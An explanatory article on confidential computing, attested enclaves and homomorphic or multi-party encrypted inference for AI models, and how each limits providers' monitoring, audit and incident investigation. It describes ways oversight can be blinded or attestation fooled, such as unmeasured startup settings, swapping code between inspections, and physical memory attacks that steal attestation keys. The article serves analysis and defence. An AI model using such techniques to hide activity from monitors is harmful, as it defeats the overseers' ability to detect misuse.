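# Confidential computing and encrypted inference as obstacles to AI oversight

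## What confidential computing and encrypted inference are

Confidential computing is a set of techniques for running software on someone else's machine without letting the machine's owner read the data. Encrypted inference, where inference means running a trained AI model on an input to get an output, goes further by keeping the data encrypted even while the machine computes on it. Both ideas come from general computer security. They matter for AI because most people use large models over a network, on computers owned by the model's developer or a cloud company. A hospital that wants such a model to summarise patient notes has to send the notes to those computers. Confidential computing lets it do so without the staff there being able to read them.

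The same protection hinders oversight, which here means someone other than the user watching, testing or investigating an AI system and how it is used. If a company cannot read a hospital's notes, it also cannot read an attacker's requests. How serious the conflict is depends on what the design protects, from whom, and who holds the keys.

### Why a prompt is normally readable

Companies have for years used disk encryption to protect stored data and TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, to protect data in transit. Neither protects data while it is being processed. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) explains that a prompt sits in memory as plaintext (unencrypted data) while a model processes it. The operating system can read it there, as can the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) and anyone with privileged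 access to the machine.

A language model cuts text into numbered pieces, turns them into lists of numbers and multiplies those by its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Properly encrypted text looks like random noise, and ordinary arithmetic on noise gives more noise. So the server has to decrypt the text first, and whoever controls the server can then read it.

A trusted execution environment (TEE), also known as a secure enclave, closes this gap with hardware. It is an isolated part of a processor or machine whose memory the owner and the operating system cannot read. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that a memory encryption engine encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. An administrator who copies the memory gets ciphertext, although the model still works on plaintext inside the TEE.

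Isolation alone does little for a remote user, because a server's operator could falsely claim to provide it. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, therefore requires the TEE to be "attested" as well as hardware-based, and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* adopts its definition. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement that lets a remote party identify the code running inside the TEE.

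*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that TEEs offer, integrity and confidentiality. Integrity means that the output came from running the stated program on the stated input. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot see the input, the output or even the program. The paper compares a TEE to a black box that conceals everything by default and reveals selected data to selected people. Whoever writes the program decides what it reveals and to whom, so a developer can write one that keeps its data hidden but still sends out a warning when it detects misuse.

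Confidential inference means running a model inside an attested TEE, so that the operator cannot read prompts, outputs or weights. Anthropic's paper treats the user's data and the model as two separate things to protect, and a service may protect only one of them. A developer that serves its own model already has the weights, so sealing them in the TEE is meant to keep them from thieves and from the owner of the machines it rents.

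### One prompt, from the client and back

Biderman, Narayan and Ré, in *Mind the Trust Gap*, published a research prototype that shows the whole path. It uses an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100, the first graphics processor (GPU) to support confidential computing. Commercial services differ in detail, but the path runs roughly like this:

1. The TEE and the user's software (the client) agree on an encryption key. The TEE's private part of it never leaves the TEE. In the prototype each session gets a new key, so someone who steals a long-term key later still cannot open old conversations.
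2. The client asks for attestation. The processor and the GPU each return a report signed with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The processor's report contains a measurement, which is a short fingerprint of the software the machine loaded when it started. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint. The client compares it with the value it expects and checks that the key belongs to this same machine.
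3. Only then does the client encrypt the prompt and send it. Load balancers and other equipment on the way carry ciphertext.
4. The processor decrypts the prompt inside the TEE, cuts it into tokens and passes them, encrypted again, across the internal link to the GPU. The GPU, switched to confidential mode, runs the model.
5. The TEE encrypts the answer and returns it. A counter on each message keeps an attacker from replaying or reordering old ones.

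The second step matters most, and a small provider has described it in detail. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) describes a journal application that sends heavy work to a rented machine on Microsoft's cloud. Before sending a password or any journal text, the application verifies AMD's signature on the processor's report, checks a fresh signed record of what the machine booted, and checks the GPU's evidence against NVIDIA's certificates. It also rejects processor firmware below a minimum version, and it sends nothing if any check fails. The expected values are in the open-source release that the user installed, so the company cannot quietly change what the application accepts.

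Few clients do all of this themselves. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, uses Intel Trust Authority, an outside verification service, to make the comparison. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the client then checks the service's result before sending data. Lugani and Narjala (2026) write in *Verifiable, private AI* that Google has added the same service to one of its confidential products so that customers no longer have to rely on the cloud provider to verify its own machines.

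Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the first technical account of the company's consumer service, describes a third arrangement. The phone checks only a front-end server and relies on that server and the machines behind it to check one another against reference values that Google keeps internally. Users of that first version therefore relied on Google's own list of approved software for the machines that ran the model. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* that in September 2026 Google published a tamper-proof public record of its server software and said that devices will be able to verify the software before they send anything.

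These protections slow inference surprisingly little, at least at modest scale. Biderman and colleagues measured a fixed delay of two to six seconds for attestation at the start of each chat. After that, the slowdown depended on model size. With 4 to 16 requests processed together, which is typical of online chat, a model with 3 billion parameters ran about 28.5% slower and one with 8 billion about 4.6% slower. Averaged over all batch sizes, queries per second fell by 22% for the 3-billion model and 0.3% for one with 32 billion, because a larger model spends more of its time on arithmetic and less on moving encrypted data between chips. The slowdown was considerably greater for batches of 32 or more. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, so the results do not show how much a frontier model spread over many GPUs would slow down.

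### What the user still has to trust

Attestation moves trust from one party to another but does not remove the need for it. The hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold are called the trusted computing base. Cohere's published list includes the processor and GPU with their firmware, Intel's verification service, the pipeline that builds the software, the software images, the policy files that govern them, and the customer's own computer. The list excludes Cohere itself, the cloud provider, the network, and the tools that schedule the work. Some vendor firmware is closed source, so attestation can show that it is genuine and which version it is, but outsiders cannot read its code.

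Designers disagree about how to draw this boundary. Cohere tries to keep the trusted set small, while Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* counts every component as trusted, from firmware through the host's operating system to the application. Apple does this because it does not want to rely on the TEE alone to stop an attacker who already controls the host. It also opens all of these components to public inspection, which seems a reasonable trade for a larger trusted set given the record of attacks on TEEs.

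A system can also end up requiring trust in a party it was meant to exclude. Biderman and colleagues intended their prototype to work without trust in the cloud provider, but they ran it on Microsoft's Azure with closed-source virtual machine code and acknowledge that their demonstration therefore requires trust in Azure.

Even when the protections work as intended, an observer can still see the timing and size of requests and the name of the model called, according to Cohere. The infrastructure operator can also stop the machine at any time.

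### Four guarantees that sound alike

Companies sell several different things under the word "private", and the differences decide what an overseer can do.

The weakest protection is zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's promise not to keep prompts and outputs once it has processed a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes this promise to eligible business customers, with one exception. OpenAI retains images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because the law requires it to report them. ZDR does not hide the prompt during processing, when it is as readable as any other unless the provider adds further protection.

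A court can also stop a provider from keeping such promises. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, cites the case in which a judge ordered OpenAI to keep "deleted" and "temporary" chats. Strict ZDR is somewhat harder for a court to undo, since there are no stored copies to preserve. But no technical barrier prevents a provider from starting to keep copies, by choice or under an order.

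A provider may also keep the data but bar staff from reading it, through a policy usually backed by access controls and logs. Whether data is retained is a separate question from who may read it. For instance, Anthropic requires business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A customer cannot tell from that requirement alone which employees can read the data. A provider can strengthen the policy with customer-managed keys, which are encryption keys that the customer controls. OpenAI is developing storage of this sort, in which its personnel have no copy of the keys. Staff then cannot read the stored records, though a model still needs plaintext when it runs.

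An attested machine whose operator cannot read it replaces the policy with a technical barrier. Kerner contrasts a vendor's promise not to look with proof that it structurally cannot. In its 2025 description, Google says that no administrator can reach user data, even through "break glass" procedures, which override normal access limits in an emergency.

Homomorphic encryption offers the strongest guarantee because the server computes on data without ever decrypting it, and only the holder of the key can read the result. *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption* (Kun, 2026) presents a Google tool for building programs that use it, but *OpenPcc* (2026) notes that overheads have so far kept cryptographic methods impractical for language models.

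Product names blur the distinction between the last two. Cohere calls its service Model Vault Encrypted, and the headline of Kerner's article describes it as encrypting inference. But Cohere sells an attested machine in which the model processes plaintext.

The table below shows what each guarantee implies. It assumes that a developer serves its own model on rented machines, that the companies keep their promises, and that nobody breaks the hardware's security protections.

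| Guarantee | User | Model developer | Cloud operator | Outside auditor | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise not to keep data | Own prompts and answers | Plaintext during processing, no record afterwards | Plaintext in memory during processing | Policies, code and settings; no past conversations | Almost nothing from the past; can order the provider to start keeping records |
| Rule that staff may not read | Own prompts and answers | Stored records, open to automated systems and to staff under exceptions | Plaintext in memory; stored records too if it holds the keys | Access logs, and records if the developer agrees | Stored records, by order to the developer |
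| Attested machine | Own prompts and answers, plus the attestation | Request sizes and timing, and whatever the attested code releases | Ciphertext, request sizes and timing | Code and measurements; no conversations | The same traces from the companies; content only from the user or from copies someone can decrypt |
| Encryption never undone on the server | Own prompts and answers | Ciphertext, request sizes and timing | Ciphertext, request sizes and timing | Code and the encryption scheme; no conversations | Ciphertext from the companies; content or key only from the user |

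The user's column hardly changes, so a customer can find it hard to tell the four apart from the outside. The court's column changes most between the staff rule and the attested machine. A judge can order a company to hand over a file it holds, but the order produces nothing useful if the company cannot decrypt the file. A judge might instead order the company to alter its software, but the altered software would have a different fingerprint, and a client like the journal application described above would refuse to connect until the user installed a new release.

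### What oversight needs to read

Oversight here means monitoring, audit and incident investigation. These need quite different material, so confidentiality hinders some more than others.

Monitoring is the continuous search for misuse or dangerous behaviour while people use a system. It requires access to the content of prompts and outputs, though a program rather than a person can read them. For some threats, it also requires knowing which requests belong together. OpenAI writes that harmful intentions often become clear only when several interactions are viewed together, such as when people probe safeguards repeatedly or coordinate across accounts. Cross-session monitoring looks for these patterns across many requests, sessions or accounts. A system's design can defeat it even if the checking program can read every word. In Google's 2025 system, a separate server exchanges the user's credentials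 for an anonymous token, outside companies run relays that hide the user's network address, and the user's identity is never sent with the data. A checker inside such a system could read a suspicious request but would have trouble telling whether ten of them came from one person or ten.

An audit is a planned examination of a system by someone independent of it. The auditor needs the source code, the finished programs and the configuration. Testing the model itself also requires either the weights or enough access to question it at length. Auditors often don't need users' conversations, so confidential services accommodate audits better than other forms of oversight, and the companies running them in some ways encourage audits. Google gave outside auditors its programs and source code. Apple publishes its software for inspection and lets researchers work on live machines in a research mode.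 But these privacy audits examine whether the company can see users' data, so a clean result doesn't show whether the model would help someone build a weapon.

Incident investigation depends on records of past activity. Investigators want the actual prompts and outputs in order, the actions an AI agent took with its tools, the model version, and some link to an account. A service that discards everything at the end of a session cannot provide these records. Google presents the discarding as a defence because it keeps attackers from accessing past data, but it also keeps investigators from accessing it. ZDR, the weakest of the four guarantees, already has this effect on the provider's side, even without a TEE. Under OpenAI's scheme, the customer may still hold the records and can choose to share them.

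Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that works on private infrastructure, argues in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and attestation can support strong safety checks without making human access routine, and that they give firmer, more auditable guarantees than policy alone. Tetali also names software updates, appeals and incidents among the challenges, and in the last two somebody usually wants to see what was said.

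### Services in use

Apple set the pattern that others have followed. Its service has five requirements: stateless computation (the machine keeps nothing after answering), enforceable guarantees (upheld by technology, not just policy), no privileged runtime access (no administrator can look inside), non-targetability (an attacker cannot single out one user's traffic) and verifiable transparency (outsiders can check the software). Verifiable transparency helps auditors, but three of the other requirements hinder oversight. Statelessness leaves investigators without records, the ban on privileged access prevents administrators from reading what users send, and non-targetability makes it hard to monitor a particular suspect.

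The main deployments, with their status in late 2026 where the companies have made it public, are these:

- Apple Private Cloud Compute (2024) handles requests too demanding for the model on an Apple device. It remains in use on Apple's own chips, and in June 2026 Apple announced an extension to Google's cloud, which began as a summer preview with some protections still to come.
- Meta Private Processing (2025) runs AI features such as message summaries for WhatsApp. It was in production by the end of 2025.
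- Google Private AI Compute (November 2025) runs Gemini models for features on Google's Pixel phones and is in use. A memory that lasts between sessions is planned.
- Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted (16 September 2026) gives each business customer a dedicated, attested deployment of Cohere's models. It went live that day at the price of the ordinary version.
- OpenAI Private Inference (test announced 25 November 2026) is open to a small group of business customers. OpenAI lists it as an alpha product and has given no date for general release.

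Two of these are changing in ways that bear on oversight. Google's service used to erase all context when a task ended. *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (Google DeepMind, 2026) announced a persistent store for each user, so that an assistant can carry on across devices. Pogorelec writes that the store stays encrypted with keys that exist only on the user's devices, and that a TEE briefly decrypts the data to answer a request, saves any new context and encrypts it again. A record of past use would therefore exist, but only the user could unlock it. Google presents the uses it describes as possibilities, not current features.

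Google's 2025 service ran models on the company's own AI chips, known as TPUs, inside what Google described as a hardened platform with properties "comparable to a typical TEE". The ordinary processors around them had an actual TEE. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported on the company's first confidential TPU, the 8tx, which pairs the AI chip with an AMD processor.

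OpenAI's test is the most consequential of the five for AI oversight because it would extend confidential computing to some of the most capable models. The company introduced the plan at its developer conference on 29 September 2026. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company is now adding confidential computing capacity for a much wider release. OpenAI pairs Private Inference with a separate system, Private Safety Processing, which automatically looks for abuse and is meant to tell OpenAI the category and severity of a suspected problem without revealing the underlying text.

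## Inference on data that stays encrypted

A model inside a TEE still works on plaintext, so a developer can put a misuse checker next to it. With homomorphic encryption, the server receives ciphertext, computes on it and returns ciphertext, so a checker there would have no plaintext to read. *EncryptedLLM* (De Castro, Escudero and colleagues, 2025) ran GPT-2, a small language model, on encrypted data.

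### A risk score the server cannot read

A very simple misuse classifier might count two kinds of warning sign in a request, multiply the first count by 2 and the second by 3, and add the results. A request with counts of 4 and 5 would score 2·4 + 3·5 = 23. The provider might want to know about any request that scores above 20.

Paillier encryption, which the cryptographer Pascal Paillier published in 1999, lets a server compute this score without seeing the counts. Here it is with toy-sized numbers:

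1. The user picks two secret primes, 5 and 7, and publishes their product, n = 35. From here on, every calculation with ciphertexts keeps only the remainder after division by n², which is 1,225.
2. To encrypt a number m, the user picks a random r and computes (1 + 35m) · r³⁵. For m = 4 and r = 2, this is 141 · 18 = 2,538, which leaves 88. For m = 5 and r = 3, it is 176 · 607 = 106,832, which leaves 257. The user sends 88 and 257.
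3. The server computes 88² · 257³, which leaves 467, and sends that back.
4. The user raises 467 to the power 12, the smallest number that both 5 − 1 and 7 − 1 divide. This cancels the random factors and leaves 1,086. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 35 gives 31. Multiplying by 3 (which undoes the 12, because 12 · 3 = 36 leaves 1 after division by 35) gives 93, and 93 leaves 23 after division by 35.

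The third step works because multiplying two ciphertexts adds the numbers inside them. The product (1 + 35a)(1 + 35b) equals 1 + 35(a + b) + 1,225ab, and the last term disappears because it is a multiple of 1,225. Squaring a ciphertext therefore doubles the number inside it, and cubing triples it. The random r keeps the operator from compiling a list of ciphertexts and the numbers they encrypt. With r = 3 instead of 2, the number 4 would have become 1,062. Because 35 is easy to factor, real keys use an n of more than 600 digits.

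The provider has run the classifier but holds only the encrypted score, 467, and cannot tell whether the actual score passed 20. To find out, it would need the factors of n, which would also decrypt 88 and 257, so in this scheme a provider that can read the verdict can also read the request.

A model that its developer trained to refuse dangerous requests still refuses them when the data is encrypted, because that behaviour is in the weights. But the refusal is encrypted like any other answer, so the provider would not know that someone had made such a request, or had reworded it and tried again many times.

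### Noise, and how to get rid of it

Paillier encryption can add encrypted numbers and multiply them by known ones, but it cannot multiply two encrypted numbers. Language models need to do this in attention, the step that relates each token (a piece of text) to the others, because it multiplies pairs of numbers that both come from the encrypted prompt. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) can both add and multiply encrypted numbers. Most work on encrypted language models uses an FHE scheme called CKKS, after its inventors Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. CKKS packs many numbers into one ciphertext and operates on all of them at once. *Cachemir* (2026), a system for generating text under encryption, packs 32,768 numbers into each ciphertext.

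CKKS gets its security from deliberate errors. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park et al., 2026) describes a ciphertext as a pair (a, b), where a is random and b = −a·s + m + e. The secret key is s, the message is m, and e is a small random error. Anyone who has s can compute a·s + b to get m + e, the message with a slight error. Without the error, an attacker who knew a few messages could solve for s with ordinary algebra.

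These errors grow as the server computes. Suppose the scheme stores every number multiplied by 100, so that 4 becomes 400 and 5 becomes 500, and encryption adds errors of 1 and 2. The server then holds 401 and 502 in encrypted form. Their sum, 903, decrypts to 9.03, which is close to the correct 9. Their product, 201,302, has been scaled by 100 twice, so the server divides it by 100 and gets about 2,013, which decrypts to 20.13 instead of 20. Errors of 1 and 2 units have become an error of 13 after one multiplication. Real systems use a scale of about a trillion (2⁴⁰ is typical), so they can tolerate many more steps.

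The division also shrinks the modulus, the number that sets the range of values a ciphertext can hold, by the same factor. One benchmark in *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a modulus made of 47 primes. Each multiplication uses up at least one, so the server can do fewer than 47 multiplications in a row before it runs out of primes.

At that point the server has to refresh the ciphertext, a step called bootstrapping. It runs the decryption procedure under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the secret key, so no plaintext appears. This resets the noise in some FHE schemes, while in CKKS it restores the modulus and adds a little error. A language model needs a great many bootstraps. In tests by You et al., one bootstrap took 18.8 milliseconds on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and still took 11.5 milliseconds when split over eight of them.

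### Why the non-linear steps cost so much

Most of a model's arithmetic is multiplying data by weights. If the server holds the weights in plaintext, this is the same kind of operation as multiplying the encrypted 4 by 2, and it takes relatively little compute. The steps between these multiplications take much more. Normalisation divides by a square root, softmax (which turns attention scores into proportions) needs exponentials and a division, and the activation functions are curves. CKKS has no division or exponentials, so designers replace these functions with polynomials, which need only addition and multiplication.

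A polynomial imitates a curve well only over a limited stretch. For the exponential function eˣ, the polynomial 1 + x + x²/2 gives 2.5 at x = 1, where the true value is 2.72. At x = 4 it gives 13, and the true value is 54.6. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...*, choose polynomials that keep the largest error on an interval as small as possible, but wide intervals still cost more. They give a bound on the degree d (the highest power of x) that is enough:

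d ≥ h · (C/τ)^(1/s)

Here h is half the width of the interval, τ is the largest error allowed, and C and s depend on how smooth the function is. Doubling the interval's width doubles the bound if the other values stay fixed. A higher degree requires more multiplications in a row, and therefore more bootstrapping.

A few of a language model's internal numbers are far larger than the rest. The server cannot see which, so for every number it has to use a polynomial that covers a range wide enough to include the extremes. Park and colleagues reduce the extremes in two ways. They put a few fixed tokens before the prompt, which makes the values that follow less extreme, and they rotate the model's coordinates so that one huge value spreads over many smaller ones. Fan and colleagues adopt both methods and add safety margins, because the polynomial would be useless for an input outside the expected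 range.

Choosing the next token is also difficult. Normally a program picks the token with the highest score and looks up its row in a table. Under encryption, the index of the chosen token is encrypted, so the server does not know which row to fetch. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025) proposes a method for choosing tokens without sorting or searching for a maximum. The method also places tokens with similar meanings next to each other in the table, so a small error in the index does less damage.

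### Speed in late 2026

Published timings are not always comparable. A model first reads the whole prompt and then produces its answer one token at a time, and many papers report only the time for reading. The table covers models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from Llama, Meta's family of freely downloadable models.

| Source | Model | GPUs | What they timed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, January 2026 | Llama-2-7B | 8 RTX 4090 | Reading 4,096 tokens, the last 128 of them encrypted | 85 s |
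| Park and colleagues, January 2026 | Llama-2-7B | 8 RTX 4090 | Each output token | 33 s |
| Fan and colleagues, September 2026 | Llama-3-8B | 1 H100 | One pass over 128 encrypted tokens | 366 s |
| You and colleagues, November 2026 | Llama-3-8B | 1 H100 | Reading 128 encrypted tokens | 94.5 s |
| You and colleagues, November 2026 | Llama-3-8B | 8 H100 | Reading 128 encrypted tokens | 25.3 s |
| Belfort, November 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 B200 | Each output token | about 0.6 s |

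Encrypted inference has quickly become faster. Park and colleagues cite a 2025 system, MOAI, that took 224.5 seconds to process 8 tokens with Llama-3-8B on a single A100, or 28 seconds per token. The system from You and colleagues processed 128 input tokens in 156.7 seconds on one A100, or 1.2 seconds per token. Some of that gain probably comes from the longer prompt, which makes better use of each ciphertext.

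Eight H100s were only 3.7 times as fast as one. You et al. attribute much of the remaining time to large matrix products and to bootstraps in normalisation and softmax that must run one after another. *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, a tutorial by Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, calls encrypted LLM inference an emerging research area.

### Bel-0

The fastest system in the table is Bel-0, from Belfort, a company spun off from the Leuven cryptography group COSIC. Belfort released it on 30 November 2026 as a research preview that anyone can try in a browser. The chief executive's announcement, *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026), calls it the first large language model to run entirely on encrypted data and more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes. Bel-0 starts answering within five seconds. Its speed is two tokens per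 second according to the announcement, and 1.7 according to Belfort's more detailed *Current limitations*. At the lower speed, a 100-token answer takes about a minute.

By Belfort's own account, Bel-0 handles at most 513 tokens per request, including a prompt of up to 128. It retains nothing between requests, so a follow-up question can't draw on earlier ones. It serves one user at a time on eight of NVIDIA's most powerful GPUs. Belfort estimates that several users sharing one GPU could get 2,800 tokens per dollar, or about $357 per million tokens, and plans to offer shared use in a production release in 2027.

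The public preview also does not keep data confidential, because all users share one secret key and Belfort has published the seed that generates it. Anyone who gets hold of a ciphertext can decrypt it, although De Poorter writes that only the user holds the key to read the answer. Belfort says this openly and tells visitors to its demo page not to enter real sensitive data. Users share a key to save storage. For every secret key, the server needs a matching set of evaluation keys (the public material that lets it multiply and bootstrap) of about 45 GB, so separate keys for a thousand customers would take about 45 terabytes. Testers have already run Bel-0 with their own keys, and Belfort says future releases will give each user or organisation a separate key.

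### Splitting the data between servers

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) avoids relying on a single key by dividing the data among several computers so that none of them holds anything meaningful on its own. Two servers can compute the same risk score this way, keeping only remainders after division by 35. The user splits 4 into 11 and 28, which add up to 39 and so leave 4, and splits 5 into 30 and 10. One server receives 11 and 30 and computes 2·11 + 3·30 = 112, which leaves 7. The other receives 28 and 10 and computes 2·28 + 3·10 = 86, which leaves 16. Adding 7 and 16 gives the risk score, 23, without either server's operator learning the counts.

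Multiplying two secret numbers is harder, because the servers have to exchange messages for each round of multiplications. According to Fan and colleagues, MPC systems can run fairly large models, and one called PUMA handles the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. But these systems exchange large volumes of data during inference. The drawbacks Park and colleagues name are the many rounds of communication with the client and the assumption that the parties do not collude. If the two operators above pool their pieces, they can reconstruct the user's data.

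That weakness could also allow oversight. The two servers could send 7 and 16 to an outside overseer, who would learn the score of 23 without receiving the request. Both operators would have to agree, and the user would have to trust at least one of them never to send anything more.

### Is it a worse obstacle than a TEE?

Homomorphic encryption makes it harder for a provider to monitor use than a trusted execution environment (TEE) does. A developer can write a TEE program that reads the prompt and sends out a warning, which is how OpenAI intends its safety signals to work. With homomorphic encryption, the server never has anything readable to check, and no change to its software would alter that. Belfort notes that the server still sees when a request arrives, how large it is and which network address it comes from. A provider could limit or block accounts on that basis, but it would be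 guessing. Looking for patterns across accounts is also harder, because in ordinary fully homomorphic encryption the server cannot combine ciphertexts made with different users' keys.

The text is readable only on the user's own device. A provider could build a checker into the client software, which might catch careless users, but someone with a serious reason to hide could write a client without the checker.

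In Fan and colleagues' design the server holds the weights in plaintext, so a developer can let an auditor examine them without any special arrangement. This also makes the design a poor choice for keeping weights secret from the owner of a rented machine. However, the auditor can't be sure which model is actually running. Belfort says that Bel-0 offers no proof of correct computation, and that the server could run a different model and return the result as a valid ciphertext. An attested TEE at least identifies its code. Allen and colleagues describe cryptographic proofs that could show that a computation ran as stated. Checking such a proof usually takes far less work than repeating the computation, but producing one would add to the already large amount of computation that encrypted inference requires.

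Encrypted records are more useful to investigators than deleted ones because, if the provider keeps the ciphertexts, anyone who later obtains the user's key can decrypt them. Investigators would have to get that key from the user or by searching the user's device.

The cost makes most of this theoretical for now. Belfort says that Llama 3.1 8B falls far short of frontier models in reasoning and knowledge. The model is also free to download, so a person who wants to misuse it in secret can run it at home, faster and with no provider involved. Encrypted inference would become a serious obstacle if it reached models that people can use only through a provider. Belfort's next two generations target models with 27 and 70 billion parameters, and the company hopes that dedicated hardware will make encrypted AI cheaper than running models in-house by 2029. Until something like that happens, the TEE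 is the main obstacle in practice, although it is the weaker of the two.

### Releasing only the verdict

An ideal system for oversight would reveal the 23, or only that it exceeds 20, and keep the 4 and the 5 hidden. The encrypted language models described above return everything to the user. Cryptographers have published more general tools that could change this, but each requires someone's agreement.

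In the simplest arrangement, the user keeps the key, decrypts the verdict and passes it to the provider. To prevent the user from lying about the verdict, the provider could demand a zero-knowledge proof, which Allen and colleagues describe as a way to prove knowledge of a secret without disclosing it. The user has to agree every time, though a provider could refuse service to anyone who does not.

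Threshold decryption splits the secret key among several parties, such as the user, the provider and an independent body, and a set number of them must cooperate to decrypt anything. They could promise to decrypt only verdicts, but the same key shares would also let them decrypt the prompt. If the rules let the provider and the independent body decrypt without the user, the user has in effect agreed in advance to trust those two.

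Functional encryption comes closest to the ideal because it allows a special key that reveals the result of one chosen function and nothing else about the data. Practical schemes exist for weighted sums such as 2·4 + 3·5, but a language model is far more complicated. Someone also has to hold the master key that produces these special keys, and users would have to accept both that party and the function it approves.

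Even a perfect release reveals something about the data. An overseer who knows the weights 2 and 3 and sees a score of 23 can tell that the two counts are 1 and 7, 4 and 5, 7 and 3, or 10 and 1. Releasing only whether the score is above 20 would reveal less, but it takes more computation because a comparison is another non-linear step.

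## What an attestation proves and what it does not

Suppose a provider promises that its server deletes every prompt after answering it. Attestation can show a client that the server is running the program the provider published. The client still doesn't know whether that program deletes prompts, or whether someone can reach them another way, for instance by tampering with the server's memory or breaking into a machine that handles them before the server does.

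People who call a service "attested" may mean that it is running specific code, that the code does what its owner says, or that nobody can bypass it. A valid attestation supports only the first claim, and only if the chip's signing key has stayed secret. The other two claims need other evidence, and in November 2026 two companies that sell TEE-based inference turned out not to have enough of it.

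### Whether the code does what its owner says

Somebody has to read the code to find out what it does, so the owner has to publish it or show it to a reviewer. The reader then has to check that the machine is running a program built from that source. The fingerprint in an attestation is computed from the finished program, and even a tiny difference in the program changes it completely. For example, SHA-256, a common fingerprint function, gives a string beginning 2cf24dba for "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". If a build tool writes the date into the program, two people who build the same source on different days get different fingerprints, and they can't tell from the fingerprints alone whether the difference is harmless or a backdoor. A reproducible build removes such differences, so anyone who builds the published source gets exactly the same program.

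Some important software has no reproducible build. Outsiders asked for a reproducible build of the firmware that starts virtual machines on Google's cloud, but *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that they did not get one, because Google builds its own version with proprietary tools.

A match only shows which program was running at the moment of the check. A provider could run the published program during inspections and a different one when it wants to read someone's prompts. A public log makes this harder. The provider records the fingerprint of every version in the log, and each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing an old entry would visibly alter all the later ones. Clients refuse to connect to a machine whose fingerprint is not in the log. To run a spying version, the provider would first have to log it, and the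 entry would remain as evidence.

NEAR AI, a company that sells TEE-based inference, records its configuration changes on a public blockchain, according to *Is private inference real yet?*, a review of such services. But the log only preserves evidence, so somebody still has to check each version for problems.

The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 issues, eight of them high severity, when it reviewed Meta's Private Processing (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). One was that the fingerprint did not cover some settings the machine loaded at startup. A malicious insider at Meta could have used them to load extra code that copied every message to a secret server, and the attestation would still have passed. The attestation therefore proved which code was running only for the parts Meta had chosen to measure. Meta fixed the flaw. The firm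 advises treating any data a TEE loads as hostile unless the measurement includes it.

A review also covers only particular code at a particular time. Phala and NEAR AI both build on dstack, an open-source package. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025) records that two consultants examined parts of two codebases between 26 May and 13 June 2025. Miller (2026), who reviews such services as a volunteer, writes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that no other professional has examined the software these providers use. Miller also knows of no private inference provider with a bug bounty (a standing reward for reporting flaws) that covers this software. *Pentest-Report ExpressVPN ExpressAI Client, Crypto & Infrastructure* (Heiderich, Bleichenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader review of one AI service in March 2026. That review covered the customer's app, the server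 code, the enclave and its attestation, the handling of keys and the cloud settings.

Kang (2026) argues in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* that providers' zero data retention (ZDR) arrangements state a policy but give users no evidence that the software enforces it. For firmer evidence than a reviewer's opinion, Kang proposes formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. Such a proof would be strong evidence about what the code does, within the limits of the specification, but it would not help if someone had stolen the chip's signing key.

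### Attacks on the hardware

In autumn 2025, academic researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could do this cheaply. Their three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, all involve attaching a device to the server's memory. The attacks affect the main TEEs in server processors: Intel's SGX, which protects a single program, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect a whole virtual machine.

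| Attack | Researchers | Affected hardware | Equipment cost | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, University of Birmingham | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | About $50 | On Intel, plaintext, which the attacker could also change; on AMD, a virtual machine with a backdoor could pass attestation |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech, Purdue | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | The machine's attestation key |
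| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue, Synkhronix | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys, which also undermined the protection of AI workloads on NVIDIA GPUs |

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix for TEE.fail. NVIDIA said that physical controls reduce the risk.

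The theft of an attestation key is worse than the theft of one machine's plaintext. Whoever has the key can sign attestations for a computer with no protection, and a client's checks will pass until the manufacturer learns of the theft and revokes the key. The attacker doesn't need to touch the victim's server, because a key from any genuine machine of the right type will work.

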